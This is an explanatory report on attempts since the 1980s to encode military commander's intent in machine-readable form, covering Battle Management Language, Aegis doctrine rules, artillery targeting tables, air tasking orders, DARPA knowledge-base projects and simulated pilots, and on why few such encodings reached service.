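# Why Formal Representations of Commander's Intent Rarely Reached Fielded Military Systems

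## What is a commander's intent, and what does it take to make it machine-readable?

A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Since the 1980s, defence researchers have tried to write such statements in a form that computers can act on, so that software could draft plans, direct units in a simulation or support a pilot in the cockpit without a person first translating the commander's prose. They produced grammars, planning programs and some successful trials, but little of that work entered service.

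The military idea is much older than computers. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan stays reliable past the first clash with the enemy's main force. So his method, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", used orders that, as Straight sums them up in *Commander's Intent*, state what to do and why but not how. Subordinates decide how to carry them out, a practice armies now call mission command. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, bases its case for the practice on the disorder of war. No plan can cover every possibility, no one person can keep up with all the decisions a fight demands, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more than headquarters does.

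Mission command depends on intent to keep subordinates working toward the same goal when they improvise. The Army requires them to act on their own when their orders no longer apply. A leader who sees an opportunity closing and cannot reach the commander must depart from the order, within the limits set by the intent.

The manual's example is the invasion of Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing. Little of the plan still worked, but the men knew its purpose. Small groups separated from their units cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed nearby Axis troops. The highest German estimates of the attackers' strength were ten times the real number.

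### Where the intent stands in an order

An American operation order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. In the Marine Corps layout, which Ettore describes in *Commander's Intent Defined*, the commander's own intent opens the execution paragraph, before the concept of operations, and the higher commander's intent appears in the situation paragraph. Every Marine should know the intent two levels up. In one of Ettore's model statements, the task is to destroy enemy radar at an objective "in order to prevent early detection of subsequent coalition air attacks". A subordinate can still use the clause after "in order to" if the radar turns out to be somewhere else.

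The U.S. Army lists three things that an intent statement may contain. The purpose ties the operation to the higher commander's intent and must give a wider reason for it than the "why" in the mission statement. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and are not tied to any particular unit. The end state describes the conditions that should hold when the operation ends, for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. The statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two echelons down can remember. Commanders write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it face to face so that listeners can ask what they meant.

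The word "may" in the Army's list makes intent hard to encode, because commanders can choose whatever format suits the situation. Ettore's definition makes the end state compulsory and the purpose optional, and he writes that the intent "is a statement, not a format". According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, the joint services widely use a pattern of purpose, method and end state, and officers often fill the statement with the what and the how when it should explain the why. Colonel Bernd Horn, in Stouffer and Farley's Canadian collection *Command Intent* (2008), adds acceptable risk to the list. In the foreword to the same volume, the researchers Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau report that commanders find the importance of intent self-evident, while scientists have yet to settle whether it belongs to a person or a group, or whether it can be measured. Competent officers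 will therefore give a programmer different answers about which fields an intent record should have.

### What "formal" adds to stored text

A command-and-control system is the software and communications through which commanders receive reports and issue orders. Any such system can store a commander's intent statement, send it to other headquarters and find every order that contains the word "bridge". But storing the statement does not by itself enable the software to determine whether a proposed attack would serve the commander's purpose or defeat it. A formal representation of intent encodes what a commander wants in a fixed vocabulary with fixed meanings, so that software can process it without a human reading it.

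American command systems exchanged data in the U.S. Message Text Format. Many fields in an operation order held values that a simulation could interpret, but the commander's intent appears in paragraph 3, the execution paragraph, which was free text.

Hieb and Schade (2007), in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, observed that modellers had well-established methods for situational awareness (a commander's picture of what is going on) but none for intent. They wanted a language unambiguous enough for machines to process automatically and expressive enough to carry a commander's goals and concept of operations. These requirements conflict because the easiest way to remove ambiguity is to shrink the vocabulary until it can express very little.

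Hieb and Schade argued that a shared data model is not expressive enough for intent. Allied forces had such a model, the JC3IEDM, a common scheme for the data that their command systems exchange. A data model defines which kinds of unit, place and action exist and how they relate. Hieb and Schade argued that a formal grammar can express intent because it has rules for combining terms into orders, much as a language needs syntax as well as a dictionary. They offered their grammar as part of Battle Management Language, a family of formal languages for orders and reports.

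Standardizing what terms mean is harder than standardizing the terms themselves. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) considers what happens when several simulations receive the same message. Each simulator runs its own state machine, a built-in table of situations and responses, and the language cannot dictate how that table turns an order into action. Two programs can both accept "seize" as a valid term and then do different things. To agree on meaning, the receiving programs would have to interpret terms the same way, and the language's designers do not control those programs.

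### One order, encoded four ways

Suppose a brigade orders one of its battalions to seize a bridge by 0600 so that the division can cross the river. A machine could represent that order at four levels, from easiest to hardest: numerical limits and if-then rules, tasks, goals with plans for reaching them, and purpose.

At the level of limits and rules, the order falls apart into conditions that a program can check by comparing numbers or matching events:

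> If the time is after 0500 and the lead company is more than 4 km from the bridge, alert headquarters.
>
> If the battalion comes under fire on the approach, return fire.
>
> If the battalion reaches phase line Alpha before 0530, halt.

Rules like these are easy to write and test. Tolk and colleagues propose collecting them in a decision matrix, a table that shows which task to perform when a given event occurs during a given activity. Their example is a unit that receives a call for fire while answering another. Under the matrix, the unit checks which call has priority and answers that one first.

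Even so, the translation takes work. A human reads "do not cross phase line Alpha" as a limit on everything else in the order, but software needs it as an explicit negative task. Vague conditions are harder to translate. "The logistical situation is sufficient to enable the attack" has to become quantities of fuel and ammunition, and the right quantities depend on the terrain, the weather, the enemy and the training of the troops, so a threshold that suits one attack will mislead in the next. The three rules above also don't mention the river crossing or show that they belong to the same operation, so a program would apply them to a different bridge that nobody needs.

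At the task level, armed forces around the world describe a job by who, what, where, when and why, the "five Ws". The U.S. Army wants all five in each task that an order assigns, with particular emphasis on the why. Here the 2nd Battalion (who) is to seize (what) the bridge (where) by 0600 (when) to let the division cross (why). Tolk and colleagues, looking at this schema as engineers, found several gaps in it, though a staff officer would consider the task complete. "Where" could be the place where the unit is or the place where the action happens. "Who" means a type of unit during planning, when any battalion with the right capabilities will do, and one particular unit once the order goes out.

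Hieb and Schade took their remedy from linguistics. Their grammar follows Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory of syntax in which each verb brings a list of the roles that must accompany it. Two principles of that theory carry over. Under completeness, every role that the verb demands must be present; under coherence, no role may appear that the verb does not allow. In an order, the task takes the place of the verb. The grammar also records who gives the order, which the five Ws leave out. In simplified form, the bridge order would look something like this:

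> **seize** | ordered by: 1st Brigade | carried out by: 2nd Battalion | object: the bridge | end: no later than 0600 | why: enable division crossing

A message that ordered a seizure without naming what to seize would fail the completeness check before any unit acted on it. If the "why" entry points to another task in the same plan, such as the division's crossing, software can also warn the battalion when headquarters cancels that task. But the line doesn't specify that the bridge has to carry tanks, or that the division cannot cross while the enemy still covers the far bank with fire.

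A human battalion commander fills in those things and more without effort. To that commander, "seize" means scouting the approaches, suppressing the defenders, clearing explosives from the spans and digging in on the far side. Army doctrine tells commanders that a mission order should never repeat standard procedures or what the force commonly understands, and should not dictate how to do the task. The order can be short because the reader already knows most of what it requires. According to Tolk and colleagues, a single term is enough when the recipient can plan and has its own resources, but a robot or program "without planning intelligence" may need every action broken down into directly executable tasks for individual vehicles and soldiers.

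So the encoder must either spell out every step or give the machine some ability to plan. Spelling out every step produces the kind of order that mission command tells officers not to write, and each added step is one more that changing circumstances can invalidate. Horn warns that mission command does not suit subordinates who lack the training to carry out decentralised tasks, and a machine that cannot plan is the extreme case of such a subordinate.

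The goal level does this. Its central entry is a state of the world, such as "the division can use the bridge at 0600", rather than an action, as at the task level. The goal has a small library of plans attached. One plan might be a direct assault from the near bank, and another might send a company across upstream in boats to take the bridge from behind. Each plan lists the conditions under which it applies (there are boats, and the current is slow enough), its steps, and a test of success. The program chooses a plan whose conditions hold, follows the steps, and switches to another plan if a step fails.

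Tolk and colleagues separate objectives that call for reaching a state from objectives that call for avoiding one. They say the difference looks trivial to human readers but has significant consequences for systems. In the bridge order, the battalion must take the bridge and keep the enemy from destroying it. Software can mark the first objective complete when the battalion takes the bridge, but it has to monitor the second from the approach march until the last vehicle is across.

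A machine given goals and a library of plans can choose how to pursue a goal, but only from the plans in the library. It cannot evaluate whether the goal is still worth pursuing, because its reasoning starts from the goal. If every plan fails, it reports failure or tries again.

The purpose level has to give the reason for the goal. For this operation, the purpose might be to get the division over the river in a condition to continue its attack, and the end state might be the division on the far bank, with the crossing site out of enemy range and the road beyond it open. The bridge is then a means, and a reader who understands the purpose knows when to abandon the task, for instance because there is a better place to cross. Hieb and Schade intended their grammar to cover this level. It formalises command intent along with tasks, so that an order can express the purpose in the same unambiguous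 language.

Having a place for the purpose is an improvement on free text, but it does not enable the receiving software to reason from that purpose. Tolk and colleagues state that a Battle Management Language communicates the results of decisions and is no part of the thinking that produces them. The Army asks a subordinate who is about to depart from an order to judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action will further the higher commander's intent. To make the first judgement about the bridge, a program would need to know which other units have built their timetables around 0600. To make the second, it would need to estimate how the division would fare at one crossing compared with another.

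Some of the commander's meaning is lost even here. "In a condition to continue its attack" needs a threshold, which raises the same difficulties as thresholds in rules. Horn's acceptable risk also needs one, specifying how many casualties the battalion should accept for an intact bridge and whether that number changes if the division can wait until noon. Commanders rarely write such figures down, so their subordinates infer them from shared training and from having worked for the same commander before.

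An encoding at any of these levels counts as fielded here when operational units receive it and use it in real operations. Demonstrations, trials and simulations do not count, even successful ones. Officers regard intent as the most important part of an order, and researchers could write at least parts of it formally, so it is puzzling that the encodings that reached the field were mostly narrow ones covering limits and tasks, and seldom goals and purposes. One possible explanation is that knowledge engineering, the work of drawing out what experts know and writing it as rules, concepts and plans, was too expensive. The systems may also have been brittle, working well on foreseen cases and failing abruptly outside them, which would be a serious fault in a tool meant for the moment when the plan breaks down. Commanders and pilots may have refused delegation, that is, giving a machine authority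 to choose and act within stated limits. Certification, the formal tests, reviews and approvals that a military system must pass before use, may have blocked systems that users would have accepted. The trials suggest a fifth possibility, that such tools are useful only when a whole chain of users and systems adopts them, so no single unit gains much by going first.

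## Which machine-readable orders did reach service?

American forces have used machine-readable orders of some kind for decades, and any explanation for the rarity of encoded intent has to account for these exceptions. Warship crews load rules into the Aegis combat system, artillery staffs enter target priorities into a program called AFATDS, and air headquarters send out their flying schedule as a formatted message. In the 1980s the Pacific Fleet also began using a planning program from a research project.

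### Rules for a ship's defences

Aegis defends American cruisers and destroyers, mainly against aircraft and missiles. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, dates its first deployment to 1983, on a new class of cruiser, and Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, describes it as vital to Navy operations. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, and its core is a computer-based "command and decision element". That element sits between the radar that finds a target and the missiles that destroy it. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), a survey from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calls this middle stage "control", in which the ship identifies targets and decides whether to engage.

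The crew adjusts the command and decision element with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the objects that the radar is tracking. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, takes the list of things a statement can test from a 1987 article by John Gersh. A rule can refer to a track's position and altitude, its course and speed, its identity, its answer to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. With invented numbers, one might read:

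> If an air track is unidentified, gives no friendly reply, is within 20 miles and is closing at more than 600 knots, treat it as hostile.

Every condition is a number or a choice from a short list. The Navy also uses "doctrine" in its ordinary sense. FAS's *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, a surface warfare teaching slide, gives the baseline doctrine for surface ships: fight offensively, "take the tactical initiative", and inform superiors of the results. No property of a radar track corresponds to taking the initiative, so officers apply that kind of doctrine themselves.

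The ship's crew writes the statements. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in its region, and its Aegis operators write general rules and rules for particular threats. The operators should revise these rules when the ship moves to another region. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the Navy's technical manuals, describes a "doctrine management" function through which the crew enters doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. The manual must also give the crew information for developing ship doctrine, emphasizing what the combat system can and cannot do.

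Engineers tested the system that runs these rules long before any crew used it. Young describes a land-based site where they assembled almost every component and simulated only the missiles and launchers, followed by live firings from a development model at sea. Each crew supplies its rules later. An officer can check any one rule by reading it, but checking how the rules work together is harder. Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships and traced much of their distrust to two causes: they did not understand how doctrine statements interact inside the system, and radar can register contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do. Her evidence is informed opinion from a few well-placed people, including a former air defence instructor, rather than a survey. It still limits what "inspectable" means, because twenty readable rules can together produce a result that nobody predicted.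 Misclassification is also a danger in any such system. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* examines a 2003 accident in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that its software had mistaken for a missile.

Once the rules are loaded, Aegis can classify a track, work out how to hit it, select a weapon and launch without human intervention, but the Navy does not let it do so. Operators monitor each stage at their consoles, the doctrine statements include a pause before engagement, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers.

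Montgomery opens with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol in the South China Sea. An accidental launch there could start a conflict with China, so the captain requires an operator's permission before any engagement. The patrol's purpose is political, and the combat system represents that purpose only as the position of a switch. A destroyer escorting a convoy in wartime could use the same rule for fast, unidentified tracks with the switch set the other way.

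American weapons policy handles intent in much the same way. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area, and under other constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. A clock and a map are enough to check the time and area limits.

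### Priorities for the artillery

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) is the Army's software for planning and directing artillery and other fire support. Units may request more fire at once than the available guns and ammunition can provide, so the commander has to set out beforehand which targets matter most and what to do about them.

Army staffs already had a compact way of writing that down. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60 (FM 6-20-10)*, its targeting manual, includes specimens of three short documents. The high-payoff target list ranks the enemy assets whose loss would contribute most to the success of the friendly plan. Target selection standards set how accurate and how recent a report must be before anyone attacks on the strength of it; a report that falls short is only a lead to follow up. The attack guidance matrix gives the timing, the method and the effect wanted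 for each kind of target. Combined and simplified, with invented values, they might look like this:

| Target | Priority | Location accurate to | Report no older than | When to attack | Effect wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence radar | 1 | 150 m | 30 minutes | Immediately | Destroy |
| Rocket launchers | 2 | 200 m | 10 minutes | Immediately | Neutralise |
| Supply point | 3 | 500 m | 6 hours | As planned | Suppress |

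A commander can read all of this guidance in a minute before approving it, and software can apply it by comparing values. Once the guidance is entered, AFATDS can rank an incoming request for fire and propose how to attack the target, while soldiers still decide and fire. Staffs filled in these tables on paper before their command systems could accept them, so much of the work of turning a commander's wishes into categories was done before programmers started.

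The table does not record why the radar comes first. Suppose it comes first because friendly helicopters will fly past it tonight. The staff knows this because it derived the list from the mission, the enemy's likely course of action and the friendly plan. If the division cancels the flight, the radar stays at the top until someone changes the entry, and the guns may use ammunition on a target that no longer matters. Army doctrine makes people responsible for noticing. When a force cannot find a high-payoff target or achieve the effect it wanted, the staff must reassess its own plan. The table has no column that would let the software do this.

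### What fits in a formatted message

Requests for fire reach systems like AFATDS as data because the armed forces standardised their messages. The U.S. Message Text Format prescribes which fields a message contains, and a U.S. Air Force training instruction requires squadrons to follow it in their standards for spoken reports too.

The air tasking order is the most ambitious use of such formatting. In one message it assigns a whole theatre's aircraft to their missions, with entries for unit, number and type of aircraft, call sign, mission type, target and time over target. The air component commander's staff writes it and sends it to the wings. Software can reject an entry with a missing field, sort thousands of lines by unit and pass each wing its own tasks. Aircrews then plan and fly the missions.

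For years, the Theater Battle Management Core System was the program behind this work. PPI's *Theater Battle Management Core System, Systems Engineering Case Study* (2005) describes its deployment at national, force and wing level. The first version arrived in 2000, five years after the contract award. The study attributes the trouble to relaxed engineering discipline and to underestimating how hard it would be to combine reused and third-party software in a system where the government supplied more than 90 per cent of the content. Neither cause concerns the difficulty of stating what an aircraft should do, so even an order made of simple fields was hard to deliver once many headquarters had to share the software.

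Some of the commander's guidance does not fit the fields and is written in prose. For example, a pilot who sees a friendly aircraft under attack needs to know whether self-defence extends to defending others. The U.S. Air Force notes that it may or may not, and that instructions on this point normally appear in the "special instructions" that accompany air operations.

The clearest evidence of the limits of formatted orders comes from engineers who tried to go beyond them. *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders* (Kleiner, Carey and Beach, 1998) describes work on the Synthetic Theater of War, a large DARPA simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted simulated units to take orders from real commanders using their real command systems. At the time, human operators typed orders into the simulation and turned its results back into reports, and a large exercise could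 need as many operators as trainees.

Kleiner and colleagues tried to map the standard messages onto the simulation's command language. Situation reports and calls for fire converted cleanly because they consisted of defined data elements, and messages of this kind passed between the simulation and the Army's systems during the 1997 demonstration. The operation order did not convert, because the intent, priorities and phasing in its free-text third paragraph relied on ordinary language, each unit's habits of speech and a broad understanding of the situation. The engineers judged that a simple and accurate automatic translation was impossible at the time. For the demonstration, people who understood both soldiering and the simulation wrote detailed orders and entered them by hand at a workstation.

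The team considered having commanders write the third paragraph as a string of standard training tasks, which the simulation could have read easily, but dropped the idea because it would have violated the principle of mission command. They proposed instead that commanders keep the familiar order but use only terms that doctrine defines.

The researchers' demonstration used the intent paragraph of a real corps order from an exercise set in Korea. They described division and corps orders as typically running to 400 or 500 pages, and this one was not unusually long. They cut the intent paragraph from 417 words to 214 by removing repetition and emphasis, and then to fewer than 100 in a matrix with a column for each of the five Ws.

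The 214-word version keeps the commander's reasoning. The corps attacks to link up with a South Korean army, which completes the encirclement of enemy forces, and it opens the way for a South Korean corps to attack north and restore the pre-war demarcation line. In the matrix, the "why" for the corps as a whole is the link-up, and the "why" for the main attack is the defeat of the enemy's counterattack forces. The matrix omits the encirclement, the demarcation line and the commander's warning about chemical attack, and it mentions the passage of the South Korean corps only in the end state.

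So if the link-up point were blocked, a subordinate would know from the matrix that the two forces had to meet, but not that another meeting place might do as long as it closed the ring. Kleiner and colleagues expected commanders to object that they needed free text for personality and emphasis, and answered that commanders should convey those face to face and keep the written order bare. That could work for a human subordinate, who also hears the reasons at the briefing, but a simulated commander has only the matrix.

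### A planning program at Pearl Harbor

DARPA had already attempted something more ambitious for the Navy. Its Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983, included a battle-management project meant to help naval staffs infer what the enemy was doing, keep track of their own forces and generate plans. According to the Good Science Project, which draws on Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, contractors on the fleet-level version built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists. From 1985 they installed the equipment in a room near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet. The room received the same data as the headquarters, but errors there could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version and reported what was wrong with it.

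The first of five planned expert systems, the Force Requirements Expert System, went into the test room in June 1986. By 1987 the fleet-level project had cut some tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the first system had gone into operation, helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. A second, shipboard version went to sea for testing in early 1986 and then on a six-month tour, but it could not run in real time and remained a prototype. Security rules also slowed the work, because many of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers on this version had no clearance. They developed it on made-up data and handed over an update twice a year.

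The Pearl Harbor program counts as fielded, though at only one headquarters. The fifteen-hour comparison covers particular planning tasks and comes from a retrospective on how DARPA served its military customers. The program encoded staff knowledge, helped officers watch the fleet, and answered their questions in a vocabulary of several thousand words. The officers supplied the purpose when they chose what to ask and what to do with the answers. Command Post of the Future, a later DARPA tool that reached the Army, also left people to interpret a commander's sketches.

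### What the fielded encodings have in common

The systems that reached service sit near the bottom of the four levels of encoding. Aegis doctrine statements are limits and rules. AFATDS guidance is mostly limits and rules too, though "destroy" or "neutralise" describes the condition the target should end up in, which is part of a goal. The air tasking order is at the task level, with fields for who, what, where and when, but much of the why is elsewhere. The Pearl Harbor program held planning knowledge but no orders. None of these systems chose among plans for reaching a goal or reasoned from a purpose. Staff did that, wrote the result as thresholds, rankings or assignments, and had to rewrite it whenever the purpose changed.

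Each of the three fielded encodings of orders covers one kind of decision and uses a small set of parameters per entry, and a person can read and understand each entry. Only two are written by the units that use them. An Aegis crew and an artillery staff write their own guidance, can change it the same day, and benefit from it without waiting for another unit to adopt anything. The air tasking order comes from a central staff and works only because every wing must accept the same format.

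Storing decision rules apart from the main program makes local changes practical. *Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008) studied this approach for two Navy combat systems, using a component called a rules engine, because a major defence system can stay in service for decades while its users' needs keep changing.

Time pressure may also explain why some machine-readable orders reached service. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces the automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic attack by air. Sanders (2009) argues that ballistic missile defence must respond nearly automatically to be effective. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* cites the Phalanx gun, which has defended ships automatically for decades, and Iron Dome, which has a fully autonomous defensive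 mode. The automatic ground-collision system on some fighters similarly takes over when the pilot has no time left to pull up.

The air tasking order takes days to prepare, but it was fielded because no staff could coordinate that many flights by conversation. The volume of flights made it worthwhile, as urgency did for the other systems. The air-defence cases also don't show that urgency alone is enough. An incoming missile leaves a crew seconds to act, but it is also unusually easy to describe by position, speed and heading, which made the rules easy to write. The effects of urgency and easily written rules therefore can't be separated in these cases. A river crossing can also be urgent, but its purpose can't be described by position, speed and heading.

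## Was it too expensive to write the knowledge down?

A program that reasoned about a river crossing would need far more knowledge than an Aegis rule contains. It would have to take into account that bridging equipment takes time to arrive, that mines slow the approach, that an enemy who loses one bridge will look for a ford, and that the division wants to fight on the far bank. Somebody has to put each fact into a form software can use. If that work cost more than the armed forces would pay, the cost alone could explain why fielded encodings mostly stopped at limits and tasks. DARPA spent several years and tens of millions of dollars trying to make the work cheaper, and it measured its progress.

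### How knowledge gets from an expert into a program

Knowledge engineering traditionally starts with an interview. *Intelligent Agents Get Smarter*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, describes the usual method, in which an expert works with a programmer, called a knowledge engineer, who first has to learn the subject. The expert explains it in abstractions, informal language and sketches. The engineer turns the explanation into precise statements, checks them with the expert and corrects any errors. This takes a long time because a finished system usually holds thousands of rules.

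Before writing any rules, the engineer needs a vocabulary, called an ontology, that lists the kinds of thing a program can reason about and the relations between them. In *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis*, Barker, Blythe and colleagues (2003) had to define "canalize", the Army's word for restricting an enemy's movement to a narrow zone. They made it a special case of the everyday action "confine", with one military unit confining another and a narrow piece of terrain as the container. Whatever the program could already work out about confining then applied to canalizing. Mistakes in the vocabulary take a lot of work to fix because every later rule uses the same terms.

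Testing shows which rules are wrong. Barker and colleagues built a program that checked battle plans for flaws, partly by comparing the two sides' combat power, which it computed from each unit's equipment and remaining strength. For a general attack it required a ratio of 3. One plan sent an aviation battalion against an armoured unit, and the program flagged the attackers as too weak. But aviation can attack armour at a ratio of 0.5, so an expert added a special case and the plan passed the check.

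That repair stays correct only as long as the facts behind it hold. If the enemy gives its tank units better air defences, 0.5 may be too low, and a new helicopter or a revised field manual could change the figure again. Someone has to notice, find the entry and check the other rules that depend on it. After paying for the first round of interviews, an army has to keep paying for this upkeep as long as the system is in service. The staff also has to spend time describing each new operation in the program's vocabulary.

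### What the High-Performance Knowledge Bases project achieved

DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases project ran for three years, ending in fiscal year 1999, and spread about $34 million over more than 15 universities, laboratories and companies. This was small by DARPA's standards. The agency had committed $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing, the programme behind the planning tool at Pearl Harbor, according to *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of DARPA's work in the field. High-Performance Knowledge Bases aimed to let developers quickly build knowledge bases of 100,000 to a million entries. Many of these would be axioms, formal statements that a program takes as true, such as "nobody can be in two places at once".

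DARPA organised the work around challenge problems, shared tests that every team could attempt. One of the battlefield problems concerned damaged bridges and tunnels. Bombing a bridge achieves little if the enemy can replace it in a few hours, so the software had to predict how an enemy would get round the damage and how long that would take. Each case described, in formal notation, the damage, the slope and soil of the banks, the depth and speed of the river, the enemy unit trying to cross and the engineering equipment nearby. The software had to return a schedule of repairs, with the equipment for each step and the traffic the route could carry afterwards.

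In June 1998 four teams attempted 20 of these problems, had a week to improve their systems and tried again. The evaluators then changed the scenario and set new problems. They scored the answers against those of human experts and gave bonus points when a program did better. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute attempted every problem and made some errors, while George Mason University attempted fewer and got more of them right. The evaluators judged that both systems performed the task at expert level. So a team could encode a narrow military skill to a useful standard in about a year.

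The other battlefield problem was to work out what an enemy division was doing from the tracks of its vehicles. The simulated data contained nearly 1.8 million reports of vehicle movements over four days, with civilian traffic mixed in. Three teams found between 64 and 85 per cent of the 726 convoys. Their systems also detected roughly 40 to 60 per cent of sites such as command posts and artillery positions, but got the type of site right, or nearly right, only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. These scores are weak evidence about the cost of encoding the knowledge, because one team found the simulated traffic too random to support the task and no human analyst attempted it for comparison.

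Broad knowledge took much more writing than knowledge of bridge repair. To answer questions about an invented crisis between Iran and Saudi Arabia, one team started from Cyc, a general knowledge base of just under a million axioms that its builders had been writing by hand for 13 years. The team still had to add some 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions. Its system's answers to new questions earned full marks for correctness about 60 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent after four days of repairs.

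Fikes and Garvey put the project's pace at roughly 10,000 axioms a year, for teams of knowledge engineers who knew in advance what the test would cover. At that pace, writing a knowledge base of 100,000 axioms from scratch would take ten years. The engineers rarely had to start from scratch, because 25 to 100 per cent of the content came from existing libraries, depending on the application and the engineer. In the bridge problem, one team wrote a single rule that using a device requires control over it. The rule covered recovery vehicles, mine ploughs and bulldozers because Cyc already grouped the actions they perform.

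The crisis team added 80,000 assertions in a year, far exceeding this pace, but automated processes and collaborators supplied some of them, so the total doesn't show how much engineers can write by hand. Dividing $34 million by the number of axioms would not give the price of each one, because the money also paid for editing tools, reasoning software and tests, which for the crisis problem alone required experts to grade more than 1,500 answers by hand.

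All these figures are for knowledge that was unusually easy to obtain. DARPA wanted problems that needed little access to military experts, so that teams would not have to wait for interviews. The bridge teams worked mainly from unclassified Army field manuals, with help from a combat engineer. Manuals give the time needed to launch a bridge, but not why a particular commander wants to cross this week or what losses would make the crossing pointless. The project therefore measured the cost of encoding written doctrine, and the unwritten part of a commander's intent probably costs more per entry.

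### Could officers enter the knowledge themselves?

DARPA concluded from the project that the bottleneck was the need to pair engineers, who lacked military expertise, with experts, who lacked engineering skill. Clark, Thompson and colleagues (2001), in *Knowledge Entry as the Graphical Assembly of Components*, regarded the lack of tools for experts to enter, query and debug knowledge as a major obstacle to deploying knowledge bases. In 2000 DARPA started Rapid Knowledge Formation to build such tools.

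SHAKEN, one of the program's main tools, gave experts a library of ready-made components for common objects and events. Experts connected the components in an on-screen diagram, and the software derived the logical axioms. In the first trial, an independent group gave four biologists a short course and asked each to encode one section of a college biology textbook. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Knowledge Formation*, another biologist judged the resulting systems' answers "mostly correct". The result was encouraging, but the trial involved four people and a text already organised for teaching. Fikes and Garvey call the result significant but not conclusive.

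The military trial was harder. Officers drew a course of action, a candidate plan for a mission, on a digital map and could state the commander's intent for the whole plan and for each task. SHAKEN then scored the plan. For instance, it gave credit for keeping a reserve and marked a plan down for sending tanks into a city without infantry to protect them in narrow streets. Barker and colleagues report that entering one plan took one to two hours, but the officers wanted it to take 15 minutes. The researchers blamed the interface, saying they had not yet found the right combination of sketching gestures and windows.

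Lieutenant Colonel Michael Bowman, who worked on George Mason's system, told AFCEA that a battalion staff usually has several hours to plan its next operation and prepares two or three courses of action. Entering them would take two to six hours at SHAKEN's pace, compared with 30 to 45 minutes at the pace the officers wanted. Barker and colleagues expected an Army laboratory to write the critiquing knowledge long before anyone used it in the field, so the staff would not have to write that part, but it would still have to enter every plan during its limited planning time.

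Writing the critiquing rules was itself difficult. For *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues ran a large experiment in which military experts without training in logic wrote rules for judging courses of action. They assessed how well the rules criticised plans and how well the experts had encoded them, because a rule can give the right answer on a test and still be too badly built to extend. They found strengths and weaknesses in the tools of the time.

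George Mason University's Disciple program let experts teach it by example. The expert worked through a problem and explained the reasoning behind each step, and the program generalised the explanation into a rule. If destroying an enemy reconnaissance outpost improved security in one plan, Disciple would apply the same reasoning to similar plans. It then tried new problems, and the expert corrected its mistakes.

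Officers who tried Disciple in an experiment noticed that it did not account for the use of surprise. Adding surprise, retraining the program and removing the inconsistencies took 90 minutes. This is one of the few published figures for a single repair. It is encouraging, but it covers one factor that officers had already noticed was missing. The training also followed a script and used a specialised vocabulary for military objects and actions. Bowman imagined an officer teaching such a program over a whole career, which would make upkeep routine. At the time of AFCEA's article, Disciple was a research prototype, and its developers expected to apply it first in teaching at the Army War College.

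### The simulated pilots

The armed forces sometimes paid for encoded behaviour, as they did with TacAir-Soar, a rule-based program that imitates the pilots of fixed-wing aircraft. It pursued goals through layered plans, coordinated with other aircraft and accepted new orders in flight, which puts it at the goal level, above anything in Aegis or the artillery's targeting tables. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break in the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War, the same exercise for which engineers had to enter Army operation orders by hand.

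*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison) describes a five-day Air Force training exercise in July 1998 in which TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties alongside people in flight simulators. It attacked air defences and enemy airfields so that the human pilots could train as part of a larger force. For the first two days it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, but the fighting kept it from its own missions. One pilot who had lost his leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and flew with it until a controller intervened, though one pilot's confusion doesn't prove that the program behaved like a human. Nielsen worked for the company that was bringing the program into military use, so the account isn't independent.

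Building it took considerable labour. Development began in 1992, about six years before that exercise, and helicopter pilots needed a separate program because their missions differ. Air Force officers had followed the technology since 1993, but a shortage of funds held back any significant effort to bring it into the service's simulators until 1997. The developers linked each rule to the doctrine, documents and interviews that supported it so that others could verify the behaviour. The links would also help an engineer find the rules affected when a manual changes.

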